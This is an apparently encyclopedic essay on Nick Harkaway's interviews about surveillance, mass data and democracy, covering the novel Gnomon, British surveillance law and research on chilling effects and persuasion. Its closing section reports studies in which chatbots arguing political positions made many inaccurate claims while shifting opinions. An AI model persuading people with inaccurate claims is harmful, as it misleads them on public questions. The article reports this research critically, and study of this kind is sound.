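# Nick Harkaway's interviews on surveillance, democracy and machine governance

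## Who Nick Harkaway is and what the interviews respond to

Nick Harkaway is the pen name of Nicholas Cornwell, a British novelist and a son of the spy writer John le Carré. He was born in Cornwall in 1972, studied politics, philosophy and sociology at Clare College, Cambridge, and worked in film before turning to novels, according to the biographical note in Morgan's *Nick Harkaway* (2011). His first novel, *The Gone-Away World*, came out in 2008. *Angelmaker*, *Tigerman* and *Gnomon* followed, then a pair of detective stories about a rich class of near-immortals, and recently two novels that continue le Carré's series. He has also written a non-fiction book, *The Blind Giant: Being Human in a Digital World* (2012). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Harkaway, Nick* describes it as guardedly hopeful that digital technology, which could dehumanise people, might also save them from slavery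 to international corporations.

*Gnomon*, which appeared in Britain in the autumn of 2017, is much darker, and Harkaway talked about politics in much of its publicity. In interviews he has argued that surveillance is a means of control, that what mass data reveals about human decision-making could undermine the case for democracy, and that people want AI because they hope something wiser will stop them from doing stupid things. He usually makes these claims in a few sentences, and some of them depend on a plot he had spent years building, so it helps to know the plot first.

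### The world of *Gnomon*

The novel is set in a near-future Britain that has replaced its government with the System, under which citizens vote continually on public matters. An AI called the Witness records everything they do. Its defenders say that it is impartial, that it sees and understands everything, that it acts only when public safety requires it, and that nobody can hack or distort it. Human inspectors review cases in which its intervention exceeds a set threshold.

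In Harkaway's *Gnomon*, the state can also read minds, using a machine that extracts a suspect's memories directly from the brain. The authorities use the same procedure to look for undiagnosed conditions. Adam Roberts, who reviewed the book for *Literary Review*, pointed out that most people in it are content to undergo this, and that despite its debt to Orwell the novel describes a happy place with little crime. The publisher likewise describes "the safest society in history". Trading privacy for safety has worked, at least for most people, which makes the regime harder to condemn than the plainly bad one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

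Diana Hunter has refused the bargain. Hay Festival's *Fictions* (2018) describes her as an ageing cult novelist who lives inside a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks electronic signals, runs a lending library and trades by barter. She wanted some of her life to be unreadable, so she sent private messages on paper, hid her transactions from the databases and taught other people to do the same. Harkaway has her admit all this and grant that the Witness is "actually quite correct" to call her a traitor to the System.

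Hunter is the first citizen to die under interrogation. Mielikki Neith, an inspector who believes wholeheartedly in the System, has to find out why. When she opens the record of Hunter's mind, she finds four other people in it: a Greek banker, an alchemist from the late Roman world, an Ethiopian painter and an intelligence from the far future. Hunter had been hiding behind their stories. Neith eventually learns that a handful of insiders, the Fire Judges, had concluded that voters would sooner or later choose something terrible and, with good intentions, had built a secret back door to nudge the results. To that extent, the impartial machine and the perfect democracy were both a fraud.

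### Snowden and the Snooper's Charter

Harkaway wrote all this during a long public argument about real surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish classified documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied. The first was a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over daily records of its customers' calls, showing who rang whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The newspapers then reported on Prism, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other firms. Later that month the *Guardian* described Tempora, a programme run by the NSA's British partner, GCHQ, which had tapped the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic in and out of Britain. GCHQ kept the content for up to three days and the records about it for up to thirty.

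The documents showed that the agencies gathered data on enormous numbers of people, most of them suspected of nothing, and then searched it for suspects. Both governments answered that the programmes were lawful and supervised. William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, told the BBC that law-abiding citizens had nothing to fear.

Meanwhile, British ministers had been openly seeking a related power in Parliament. The draft Communications Data Bill of 2012, which critics nicknamed the Snooper's Charter, would have made internet and phone companies keep records of their customers' browsing, messages and calls for a year. Nick Clegg, the deputy prime minister, blocked it in April 2013, some weeks before the first Snowden story. Theresa May, the home secretary, returned to the idea after the Conservatives won a majority in 2015, and the Investigatory Powers Act became law on 29 November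 2016, when she was prime minister.

Under the Act, the government can order companies to keep a record of the internet services each customer connects to for up to twelve months. The Act also gave an explicit legal basis to the bulk interception that Snowden had exposed, to bulk hacking, and to the agencies' large databases of personal information. In exchange, it introduced a requirement that a judicial commissioner approve a minister's warrant before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. Ministers thought this made surveillance more open, while opponents thought Parliament had legalised scandalous practices.

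### A warning, a lament, and a warning again

Harkaway has given two accounts of how the novel ran into these events. The first, *Regarding Gnomon* (2017), appeared on his blog on 12 January. He wrote that the book began as a collision of images: a man in a locksmith's shop, an angel in a prison made of light, a swimmer in front of a huge shark, and a detective struggling to make sense of them. He normally plans a story before writing it, but this time he tried what he took to be the novelist William Gibson's method and started without a plan. As a result, he seemed to be starting a new book every four months or so.

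For much of the first two years of writing, Harkaway wrote about his imagined Britain sliding through "a kind of doorway of liberal good intentions" into totalitarianism. He expected to publish a timely warning about where laws like the Snooper's Charter might lead. The bill was then, as he put it, dead in a Whitehall folder. In June 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union, and in November the United States elected Donald Trump. Harkaway blamed Brexit on people who had teased out British prejudice to the benefit of a tiny oligarchy, and admitted he could not begin to anticipate what Trump would bring.

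Curiously, he did not mention the Investigatory Powers Act, which had been law for six weeks when he posted this. It was the kind of law he had meant to warn against, but it no longer seems to have been what frightened him most.

The second account comes from a later post by Harkaway, which the technology columnist John Naughton quoted at length in *Global Warning*, on the blog Memex. Naughton dates the post only to "before publication". But in it Harkaway complains that May's government and Jeremy Corbyn's Labour are doing nothing while time runs out for the Brexit talks, so he probably wrote it between late March 2017, when Britain gave formal notice that it was leaving, and that autumn.

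Harkaway recalled that in 2014 he set out to write a short, playful book in the manner of Umberto Eco and Jorge Luis Borges, full of unreliable narrators and criminal angels, that would also warn against creeping authoritarianism. He reasoned that a liberal democracy may one day elect a monster, so legal protections against its government have to be in place before then. By April 2016 he believed the warning was too late. The book seemed to him "a sort of melancholic state of the nation", and he thought things might get better from there. He had half expected Brexit but not Trump, and after both he said, "now I'm pretty sure I did write a warning after all."

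The two posts differ slightly. In the January 2017 post, the slide into totalitarianism takes up much of the first two years' work. In the later post, the warning comes at the end of a list of literary games, after which the book's account also includes doubts from April 2016 that the January post does not mention. The sources also disagree about when Harkaway began. The *Guardian* has given 2013 and the later post gives 2014, while in January 2017 he wrote that he did not remember. According to the publisher's blurb, which Pett (2017) reproduced in a review, the book took "more than three years", which fits 2013 slightly better but does not rule out 2014. The date has some bearing on what prompted the book, because a 2014 start would put all of the work after Snowden, while a 2013 start might not.

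Harkaway has given a reason to be cautious about such recollections. He wrote in CrimeReads' *Back to the le Carré Circus* (2026) that authors answer questions about their influences with "more or less fictionalised answers". He described a dinner where his father explained, with passion and precision, what had shaped the novel *Single & Single*, until Eric Abraham, for whom Harkaway was adapting it for television, gently pointed out that le Carré was describing the book he was writing at the time. The blog posts are open to a similar doubt, because Harkaway wrote both after the votes of 2016, with a novel to promote. Probably a warning about surveillance was part of the plan from early on, and the votes changed how urgent it looked to him. He was still revising in 2016 and 2017, so the votes may have changed the text too, but neither post identifies a passage he changed because of them.

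By 2019 he had a theory of why people voted as they did. Citing the sociologist Anthony Giddens and the philosopher Bruno Latour, he told Peper (2019), in *An Interview with Nick Harkaway*, that people once knew who they were from their family name, village, religion and trade. As those ties weaken, he argued, people seize on a single point of identity, and he gave fundamentalism, Trump and Brexit as examples. On this view such choices "aren't political decisions at all", because people make them to protect the self. The argument seems to reflect his Cambridge degree. He presented it as a theory, without evidence, and it fits a little awkwardly with his January 2017 post, which blamed Brexit on an elite that had stirred up prejudice. An elite can exploit a need it did not create, but he did not make that connection in the interview.

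### The record, 2017 to 2026

His public appearances for *Gnomon* began with *Who's Looking At You?*, a BBC Radio 4 documentary he presented. Foucault News' *Who's Looking At You?* (2017) dates it to 17 October 2017. According to the programme note, he argued that surveillance had become more penetrating than ever and that the public needed to discuss it before it was too late. The note lists prosecutors using data from pacemakers as evidence, a former head of the CIA admitting that "we kill people based on meta-data", and scientists recovering a clear image of a face from a monkey's brain. The last example is the closest to the machine that reads Hunter's memories. The note also says that big data could make people richer, healthier and safer, provided that citizens control it.

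In early November he joined Helen Lewis and Stephen Bush on the New Statesman podcast to talk about surveillance and privacy, in an episode that opened with the resignation of the defence secretary, Michael Fallon. The American edition led to more interviews in January 2018. WNYC, a public radio station in New York, interviewed him for *Nick Harkaway's New Dystopian Novel* and announced a conversation with Jenn Northington at a Brooklyn bookshop on 16 January. WAMC, another public radio station, released a podcast on the book. On 24 January Penguin Random House released *Nick Harkaway on surveillance states and modern science* (2018), an episode of its own podcast advertised as covering subjects including "mind-blowing real-life technology".

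He took the novel to the Hay Festival that May. On 16 August he appeared at the Edinburgh International Book Festival with William Sutcliffe, whose novel *We See Everything* is about drones. Always Reading's *My second day at the Edinburgh Book Festival* (2018) is an audience member's account of the day.

The notes for these events give little more than a subject. The printed interviews are far more useful for understanding Harkaway's reasoning, and Peper's, which the *Los Angeles Review of Books* published on 17 February 2019, is among the fullest. In it, Harkaway claims that surveillance is always about control and remarks that people build AI in search of a wise friend. He made the remark about AI nearly four years before the release of ChatGPT.

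Later publicity turned to Harkaway's father, John le Carré, who died in 2020. In *Karla's Choice* (2024), Harkaway took over his father's spymaster, George Smiley. *Upcoming May events* (2025), on the le Carré website, announced that Harkaway would appear at CrimeFest in Bristol, at the Charleston Festival, and at Hay with the lawyer Philippe Sands. He also chose his father's best novels for Five Books.

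Harkaway's second Smiley story, *The Taper Man* (2026), went on sale in Britain on 5 November 2026. The next day, Little Atoms released *Nick Harkaway's The Taper Man*, a podcast conversation with Neil Denny, and a magazine published an interview by Dempsey (2026), *‘If You’re Not Taking Risks, Why Write?’*. On 18 November the national-security site Lawfare released a podcast, *The Enduring Appeal of George Smiley* (2026), in which Michael Feinberg and Harkaway discussed fact and fiction in spy novels.

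*Writer Nick Harkaway expands his father John le Carré's spyverse* (Lawless, 2026) is an Associated Press interview published on 7 November. In the new novel, Smiley goes to Los Angeles in 1965 to pursue a Soviet sleeper agent. Harkaway said that writing a Cold War story in 2026 is like "writing in the mirror". He found the world situation alarmingly similar and alarmingly different, with many of the same discussions still going on. He contrasted the British service, which watches and listens, with le Carré's fictional CIA, whose officers think of themselves as warriors and will break moral boundaries to win.

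Harkaway said that his father was always in trouble in Britain for taking the glamour out of intelligence work, by showing that the people who do it are sometimes hungover or divorced, and that the stupid ones sometimes overrule the clever ones. He did not mention AI or data collection, but the citizens of *Gnomon* trust the Witness because they believe it has none of the failings his father described.

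## Surveillance as a means of control

Harkaway thinks that watching people is a way of controlling them, whatever the watcher's motives, so his objection to surveillance would apply to the Witness even if the machine worked exactly as its defenders claim. He made this case in interviews with Richard Lea in the *Guardian* in 2017 and with Peper in 2019. In both he was talking about a novel, and he didn't set out the steps of his argument in order.

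Harkaway argues that everyone has something to hide, although most people don't yet know what it is, and that people behave differently when someone is watching them. He therefore sees surveillance as "always and forever" about control, as he told Lea, or "first and always", as he put it to Peper. In the *Guardian* interview he concludes that a state can be justified in watching people it has reason to suspect, but not in collecting data on everybody.

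Those steps are not enough to support that conclusion. A wiretap on one suspect also exposes secrets, changes behaviour and gives the police some control over them, and Harkaway accepts that such a wiretap can be right. So something else must make mass collection wrong, and he says much less about what that is.

### Something to hide

Harkaway complained to Peper that people "immediately default" to discussing whether they have anything to hide. His own answer was "Yeah, you do, you just don't know what it is yet." It might be an undiagnosed illness, "your union instincts", or a habit of playing the online game Fortnite, from which an employer could draw conclusions about a worker's impulses. William Hague defended the intelligence agencies by saying that law-abiding people had nothing to fear. Harkaway's examples mostly concern work, but his answer applies to the intelligence agencies too,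 because people rarely get to choose who will eventually interpret their data.

Other critics have answered Hague's argument differently. *Surveillance* (Baraniuk, 2014) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier asks people who claim to have no secrets what they earn and what they fantasise about, and they refuse to tell him. *The NSA has us all trapped* (2013), a column in The Japan Times, points to people who have done nothing discreditable and still have good reason to worry, such as journalists protecting their sources. Both replies depend on secrets that people already know they have, whereas Harkaway addresses someone who honestly can't think of one.

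The legal scholar Daniel Solove had already described how this could happen in a 2007 article on the "nothing to hide" argument. Through what he called aggregation, facts that seem harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when combined. A purchase, a journey and a phone call may together suggest an illness that the patient has told nobody about. Harkaway's reply to Hague requires only that people cannot foresee what their data will reveal. The stronger claim, that such inferences can show more about people than they know themselves, matters for his argument about democracy.

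British employers had already acted on "union instincts", using fairly primitive technology. In 2009 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, raided a firm called the Consulting Association and found files on more than 3,000 building workers. Over forty construction companies had used the firm to check people before hiring them, and many entries recorded union activity or complaints about safety. The Metropolitan Police later accepted that officers had passed information to blacklisters. Workers knew they belonged to a union, but most did not know that a file existed or why the job offers had stopped. The case also supports Harkaway's decision to treat state and corporate surveillance together, since information moved from one to the other.

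His medical example is weaker, because many people would be glad if their doctor, rather than their insurer, noticed a latent illness. The note for his BBC programme, which Foucault News reproduced, likewise makes the benefits of big data depend on citizens' control of it. So the reply gives everyone a reason to care who holds their data, but does not show that nobody should hold it. Harkaway seems to have seen this limit, because he told Peper straight afterwards that hidden secrets were "not actually the point". He was more concerned about the effect of surveillance on the people under it.

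### What watching does to people

Harkaway said surveillance can make people "more cautious or more rash". The caution is the familiar chilling effect. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, put it more strongly in a talk reported by the University of Cambridge. He called surveillance toxic because it leaves people free to do only what the rest of society will tolerate, and "for all time". The permanence matters because a stored record can outlast the standards that applied when it was made.

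Writers were among the first to report such an effect after Snowden's disclosures. PEN, an organisation that defends writers' freedom of expression, surveyed more than 500 American writers. One in six had avoided writing or speaking on a topic they thought would bring surveillance, and nearly one in three had cut back on or avoided social media, according to Privacy SOS's *Writers and artists pen letter against mass surveillance*. These figures are weak evidence because the writers were describing their own motives to a body that campaigns on the subject, and they are probably more alert to the issue than most people. The Pew Research Center asked American adults a similar question in a survey published in 2015. Among those who had heard of the government programmes, about a third had taken at least one step to hide or shield their information.

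Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, looked for the effect in people's behavior. For *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), he selected 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. The subjects came from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Reading the articles is lawful, but a reader might worry that it looks suspicious. Penney tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 and tested whether the pattern changed in June 2013, when the Snowden stories began.

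Views fell at once, by between a fifth and just under a third depending on the calculation. The trend in traffic to these pages also reversed, from rising before June 2013 to declining afterwards, which suggested to Penney that the effect lasted. Sets of less sensitive articles showed no comparable change, so a general loss of interest in Wikipedia can't easily explain the result.

Still, page counts do not explain why readers stayed away. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the break, and wars affected individual pages so much that Penney repeated the analysis without the article on Hamas. Readers were also moving to phones, which the public counts of Wikipedia traffic mostly left out. That could exaggerate a slow decline, but it would hardly produce a sudden one in a single month. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a related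 fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after the same revelations, which makes coincidence less likely. On balance, the studies support a real but moderate chilling effect, though they fall far short of showing that a population under surveillance stops thinking for itself.

Penney has since modified the explanation, arguing in a 2022 article and in his book *Chilling Effects: Repression, Conformity, and Power in the Digital Age* (2025) that fear of punishment is only part of it. People who feel watched and unsure of the rules tend to do what they think others expect, so surveillance produces conformity as well as silence. This account is closer to Crowcroft's worry and to Harkaway's idea of a pressure to which the mind responds in ways that are "not straightforward".

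There is some evidence from workplaces for the less discussed half of Harkaway's claim, that surveillance can make people more rash. In *Stripped of Agency* (2021), Chase Thiel and colleagues told some of a group of American employees that they would be electronically monitored, then gave the whole group a chance to cheat. The monitored employees cheated more. The researchers argue that monitoring weakened people's sense of responsibility for their own conduct. The effect was smaller among employees who thought their employer treated them fairly. A short experiment with American workers can't settle how citizens respond to a state, but it suggests that surveillance is a less reliable means of control than its supporters and critics tend to assume.

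### East Germany, Tunisia and the Panopticon

Harkaway gave Peper three examples of what such pressure can lead to, and two of them have problems. The first is East Germany. He said that when the files of the Stasi, its secret police, came out, they showed that "basically one-third of the population was spying on the rest", and that many of the spies were horrified because they did not remember doing it.

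Harkaway's fraction for informers is far too high. Helmut Müller-Enbergs, a historian who worked at the archive of the Stasi files, put the number of unofficial informers in 1989 at about 189,000, a little over one per cent of the country's some 16.4 million people. Adding the roughly 91,000 full-time staff brings the share to less than two per cent, and another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, has argued that the count of informers is much too high. At the other extreme, the journalist John Koehler suggested one informer for every six or seven citizens, by including rough guesses about people who passed on information only occasionally. Even that is about half of Harkaway's figure. He may have confused informers with the people on whom the Stasi held files, whose number writers often put at around six million, or a third of the population.

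At least one famous case supports his claim about forgetting. The novelist Christa Wolf learned from the files that the Stasi had registered her as an informer between 1959 and 1962, and said in 1993 that she had repressed the memory. Former informers have an obvious motive to say this, and Harkaway conceded to Peper that "you can be skeptical about that". Some who said they did not remember informing may have been telling the truth because they never knew they had done it, since Stasi officers also drew information out of people who did not realise whom they were talking to. None of this shows that collaboration "in a fugue state" was common, and historians cannot establish that by counting registration cards, which do not record what anyone later remembered.

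Economic research on East Germany supports his argument better. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compares neighbouring counties on either side of district borders, where the Stasi had recruited informers at different rates. In places with more informers, the damage lasted long after reunification, with people trusting one another and public institutions less and earning lower incomes.

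The second example is "a fruit-seller setting himself on fire in a marketplace". Harkaway gave no name, but he almost certainly meant Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in the Tunisian town of Sidi Bouzid. On 17 December 2010 a municipal inspector confiscated Bouazizi's goods and scales, and the governor's office refused to hear his complaint. He set himself alight outside the governor's building, not in the market, and died on 4 January 2011. The protests that followed drove out President Ben Ali ten days later.

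Bouazizi's grievance was years of harassment by police and officials who took his stock and, according to his family, wanted bribes. Data collection had no obvious part in it, though the example isn't absurd, since Tunisia was a police state that censored the internet and spied on dissidents. His death shows what arbitrary power can do to a person, which supports Harkaway's point about control but adds little to his point about surveillance. Harkaway could have used East Germany again as an example of resistance, since crowds began occupying Stasi offices in December 1989, although the Soviet Union had stopped supporting the regime by then.

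His third example is the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a circular prison in which an inspector in a central tower could see into every cell. The prisoners could not see the inspector, so they would have to behave as if he were always watching. Harkaway quoted Bentham's description of it as "a mill for grinding rogues honest" and called him half right, because a millstone can force compliance but "also creates explosive resistance".

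The quotation is accurate but omits the end of Bentham's phrase, which comes from a letter to the French politician Brissot and continues "and idle men industrious". The omitted words fit the history of the design, because Bentham took the idea from his brother Samuel, who had devised it to supervise workers on a Russian estate. A famous image of state surveillance therefore began with an employer. That origin would have been useful to Harkaway in an interview where most of his examples were about work. But the British government never built Bentham's prison, so the Panopticon provides no evidence of whether such a building produces honesty or revolt.

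Bentham also wanted the public to be free to enter the tower and watch the inspector. In that respect his scheme was more open than the arrangements that worried Harkaway in 2017. According to the note for the BBC programme, the programme examined people who claim the right to keep their own secrets while demanding that everyone else give up more of theirs.

### Is it always about control?

Whether Harkaway is right that surveillance is "always and forever" about control depends largely on what "control" means. He explained it to Peper as control "of the environment and of people as an environment". The sociologist David Lyon defines surveillance similarly broadly, as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details for purposes of influence, management, protection or direction. By that definition, a hospital monitoring its patients is conducting surveillance, and it does aim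 to affect what happens to them. Harkaway's claim is then true, but it applies to nurses as well as the Stasi and gives no reason to object to either.

If "control" means making people do what the watcher wants against their own interests, it is objectionable, but then surveillance is not "always" a means of control. Public health officials who track a measles outbreak, for example, mostly want to stop it. The claim is easier to defend as a warning that whoever holds detailed records on people can use them for control, whatever their original purpose, and that the people in the records will usually find out late. The building workers' blacklist fits this reading, and so does the System in *Gnomon*, a trusted machine that the Fire Judges, with good intentions, used for their own ends.

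### Targeted and mass collection

Harkaway's printed interviews contain little about Snowden's documents, although these would have been the obvious evidence for his objection to collecting data on everybody. He names neither Snowden nor GCHQ in the Peper interview or in *Regarding Gnomon*, where his remark about the Snooper's Charter is the closest he comes. No direct comment from him on either has surfaced in print, but he may have discussed them when he talked about surveillance and privacy on the New Statesman podcast in November 2017.

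Harkaway spoke more freely about other secret state activity in The Herald's *Alternative reality*, an interview about *Tigerman*. He said his wife ran the legal charity Reprieve, so rendition (the secret transfer of prisoners between countries), drone strikes and the death penalty were regular subjects at dinner. He said that Russia and states that torture their own citizens had adopted the language Britain and America used to justify their actions after 11 September 2001. This argument about precedent also applies to surveillance, because a government that defends watching everyone as a sensible precaution gives other governments the same defence.

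PEN America's *A Stand for Democracy in the Digital Age* gives a reason for distinguishing targeted from bulk surveillance, which Harkaway's own argument lacks. More than 500 authors signed the appeal, including Umberto Eco, one of Harkaway's models for *Gnomon*. It objects that mass surveillance "treats every citizen as a potential suspect" and so overturns the presumption of innocence. A warrant against a named person requires somebody to give a reason for suspecting that person, whereas bulk collection gathers everybody's data before an analyst decides, and has to give reasons for, whose to examine.

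Defenders of surveillance reply that a computer holding somebody's data is not the same as a person reading it. In bulk interception, software discards much of the traffic from a cable and searches the rest for particular phone numbers, email addresses or patterns, and analysts see only a small part of the results. Harkaway built this defence into his novel *Gnomon*, where citizens of the System find it reassuring. A passage quoted in a 2018 Tor.com review, *Gnomon by Nick Harkaway*, describes more than five hundred million cameras, microphones and other sensors, with "not one instant of it accessed initially by any human being".

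The most serious challenge to the distinction came from David Anderson, a barrister who was then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. While the Investigatory Powers Bill was going through Parliament, the government asked him whether the agencies needed the powers in it. His *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (August 2016) examined bulk interception, the bulk acquisition of communications data, the use of bulk personal datasets, and bulk equipment interference, or large-scale hacking. His small, security-cleared team questioned the agencies, read their internal documents and reviewed about sixty case studies.

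Anderson found a proven operational case for the first three. For bulk hacking, which the agencies had not yet used under the proposed power, he found a distinct but not yet proven case. His reasoning goes against Harkaway's conclusion. Targeted surveillance needs a target, and sometimes the agencies don't have one. They may know only that a phone overseas has been in contact with a terrorist group, and need a large body of records to find out whose phone in Britain it has called. Anderson asked in each case whether another method would have worked, and concluded that the alternatives were often slower, more dangerous or less effective. Some would have been more intrusive, because investigators would have had to look closely at many innocent people to rule them out.

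Jamie Bartlett, who studied social media at the think tank Demos, makes a compatible political argument in Eurozine's *Jamie Bartlett*. He says that a democracy needs strong intelligence agencies with public support, that these agencies must become more open, and that privacy is getting easier in any case.

Harkaway cannot answer Anderson by saying that bulk powers are useless. That argument would be stronger against the NSA's collection of domestic phone records, the programme in Snowden's first story. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2014 that it could not identify a single case involving a threat to the country in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. But that finding covered only one programme, and Anderson's evidence for the British powers is stronger than anything Harkaway offers against them.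 Anyone who claims that mass collection can never be justified now has to explain why the attacks it helps to prevent do not justify it.

Anderson, though, was asking whether the powers work. He left Parliament to decide whether they were proportionate or desirable, and most of Harkaway's argument concerns the harms that Parliament had to weigh. One of these is the chilling effect, which doesn't depend on an analyst opening a file. Penney's readers avoided Wikipedia articles because they had heard about collection in general, and few of them can have been under investigation. A safeguard that applies only when somebody looks at the data doesn't help people who have already decided not to read an article.

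Paul Bernal, a law lecturer, makes a related complaint in *Data gathering, surveillance and human rights*. Sir Malcolm Rifkind, who chaired Parliament's intelligence committee, had described a balance between an individual right to privacy and a collective right to security. Bernal calls the debate "miscast". If surveillance discourages lawful reading and argument across a population, privacy is a collective interest too.

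The chilling effect in Penney's data may have come from Snowden's disclosures, as a defender of surveillance could argue, since people cannot be frightened by a programme they have never heard of. But secrecy would then be the safeguard against that fear. Voters could hardly have consented to the practices Snowden revealed. Even most political decision-makers had not known about them, according to *Mass surveillance*, Omtzigt's report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly.

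In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception does not in itself breach the right to privacy, but that Britain's earlier regime had done so, partly because no independent body had to authorise the warrants. By then, the 2016 Act had added judicial approval. Critiques of the Act such as Verfassungsblog's *How the UK passed the most invasive surveillance law in democratic history* (2016) argued that, even with its safeguards, it reached into the life of every citizen.

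Harkaway's best answer to Anderson is probably his warning, in the blog post that Naughton quoted on Memex, that a liberal democracy may one day elect a monster. Anderson's case studies came from agencies working under a government that mostly obeyed its own laws. A later government would inherit the equipment and the databases, and with a majority in Parliament it could repeal the safeguards. A bad government could also abuse targeted surveillance, but it would have to start from scratch with each new enemy, whereas bulk collection would already have given it records on all of them.

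## Whether data about voters undermines democracy

The chilling effect requires people to know, or at least suspect, that somebody is watching them. Harkaway's other argument about mass data applies even to people who suspect nothing. He made it to Richard Lea in the same 2017 *Guardian* interview, and in outline it goes like this:

1. Whoever holds enough data about a person can know more about that person than he or she does.
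2. Such knowledge makes it possible to manipulate the person's choices.
3. Democracy and free markets rest on the idea that people can decide rationally in their own interest.
4. So mass data threatens both.

The second premise does not follow from the first, so each needs its own evidence. A doctor may know better than the patient that the patient will keep smoking, and still be unable to prevent it. Manipulation does not require such knowledge either, since tobacco companies sold cigarettes for decades to people they knew almost nothing about.

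By 2019 Harkaway was also worried about the ability to make "decently sensible decisions", on which democracy and capitalism depend. He asked Peper what happens when information technology and brain science "begin to unpick our decision-making" and that ability turns out to be radically flawed. He had no answer, and said he would tell Peper if he figured it out.

If voters choose badly even when left alone, that is a deeper problem than manipulation. When somebody manipulates voters, Parliament can ban the technique or fine the firm to protect the choice they would otherwise have made. But if that choice was never much good, removing the manipulator restores nothing worth having, and no privacy law will help. The two worries also conflict, because data can't destroy an ability that nobody had. In *Gnomon*, one leads to the other when the Fire Judges decide that the voters can't be trusted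 and therefore begin to rig the votes.

### What a computer can know about a person

The best-known evidence for the first premise is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), a study of 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model predicted their scores from their Facebook Likes, and some of their Facebook friends judged them using a shorter questionnaire. The correlation with the volunteers' own answers was 0.56 for the computer and 0.49 for the friends, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

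The computer model needed ten Likes to judge someone's personality better than a work colleague could, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a relative and 300 to beat a spouse, according to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality*. The average user had about 227 Likes.

The gap between the computer and your friends is smaller than this makes it sound. One of the paper's reviewers put the correlations in plainer terms in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, on the website of Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests. If you rate yourself above average on a trait, your friends will guess this 74.5 per cent of the time and the computer 78 per cent. The reviewer also noted that the friends and the computer picked up largely different things.

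More importantly for Harkaway, this comparison could never have shown that a computer knows people better than they know themselves, because it treated their own descriptions of themselves as correct. A perfect score would mean only that the computer had reproduced what they already believed. If a man describes himself as calm but his Likes suggest that he is anxious, the computer's score falls, even if his wife and his doctor would agree with it.

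This objection doesn't apply to one result in the paper. The researchers examined outcomes including substance use, political attitudes and physical health, and the computer's judgments predicted some outcomes better than the volunteers' own personality scores did. But people know things about themselves that a personality score doesn't measure, such as whether they take drugs.

A modest version of the premise has better support. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire compared people's ratings of themselves, and their friends' ratings of them, with tests and observed behaviour. Friends were more accurate about traits such as intelligence and creativity, though not about anxiety. If friends can see things we miss about ourselves, a company with years of our searches and purchases probably can too, plausibly including an undiagnosed illness. But detecting such things is far from knowing the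 whole person better, and even further from knowing how to change their vote.

### Whether personal data makes persuasion stronger

Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, boasted of its personality profiles of American voters. After going through the firm's files, the Information Commissioner's Office reported in 2020 that the firm's predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for the people whose data it had used to build its models. Some of the firm's staff had doubted the predictions.

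Researchers have since tested the second premise more directly, by giving a persuader personal data about some people and not others. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the largest test. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The researchers used 19 language models and 707 issues, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

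Some of the chatbots received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, in the participant's own words. Others were trained on conversations that also included nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. In a third version, a second model used all this information to pick the most promising of several replies. Without personal data, a conversation moved opinion by 8.5 points on average. Personalisation added 0.43 of a point, about a twentieth of that, and no method added more than one point.

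The researchers gained much more by telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. In the combinations they estimated to be most persuasive, almost 30 per cent of the checkable claims were inaccurate. Harkaway was right that a machine can shift people's opinions, but on this evidence it does so mainly by saying a great deal about the subject, and only slightly by using information about the listener.

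Newer work mostly points the same way. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set chatbots against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and the chatbots won by 4.6 points. The chatbots wrote 294 words per reply, almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it only drew with debaters who had since been coached. The role of facts is somewhat uncertain, however. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but telling the chatbots to use information made some models more persuasive and OpenAI's GPT models less so.

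Some evidence also supports Harkaway. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) refers to a consensus that personalisation is decisive, and cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent. But the experiment compared GPT-4, which had personal data, with human opponents who had none, so the figure mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the machine. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings "conflicting" and suggests that they may differ because some researchers personalise using people's existing preferences and others use characteristics such as age and gender. It also cites the view that personalisation needs richer material to work, such as personality traits or moral outlook.

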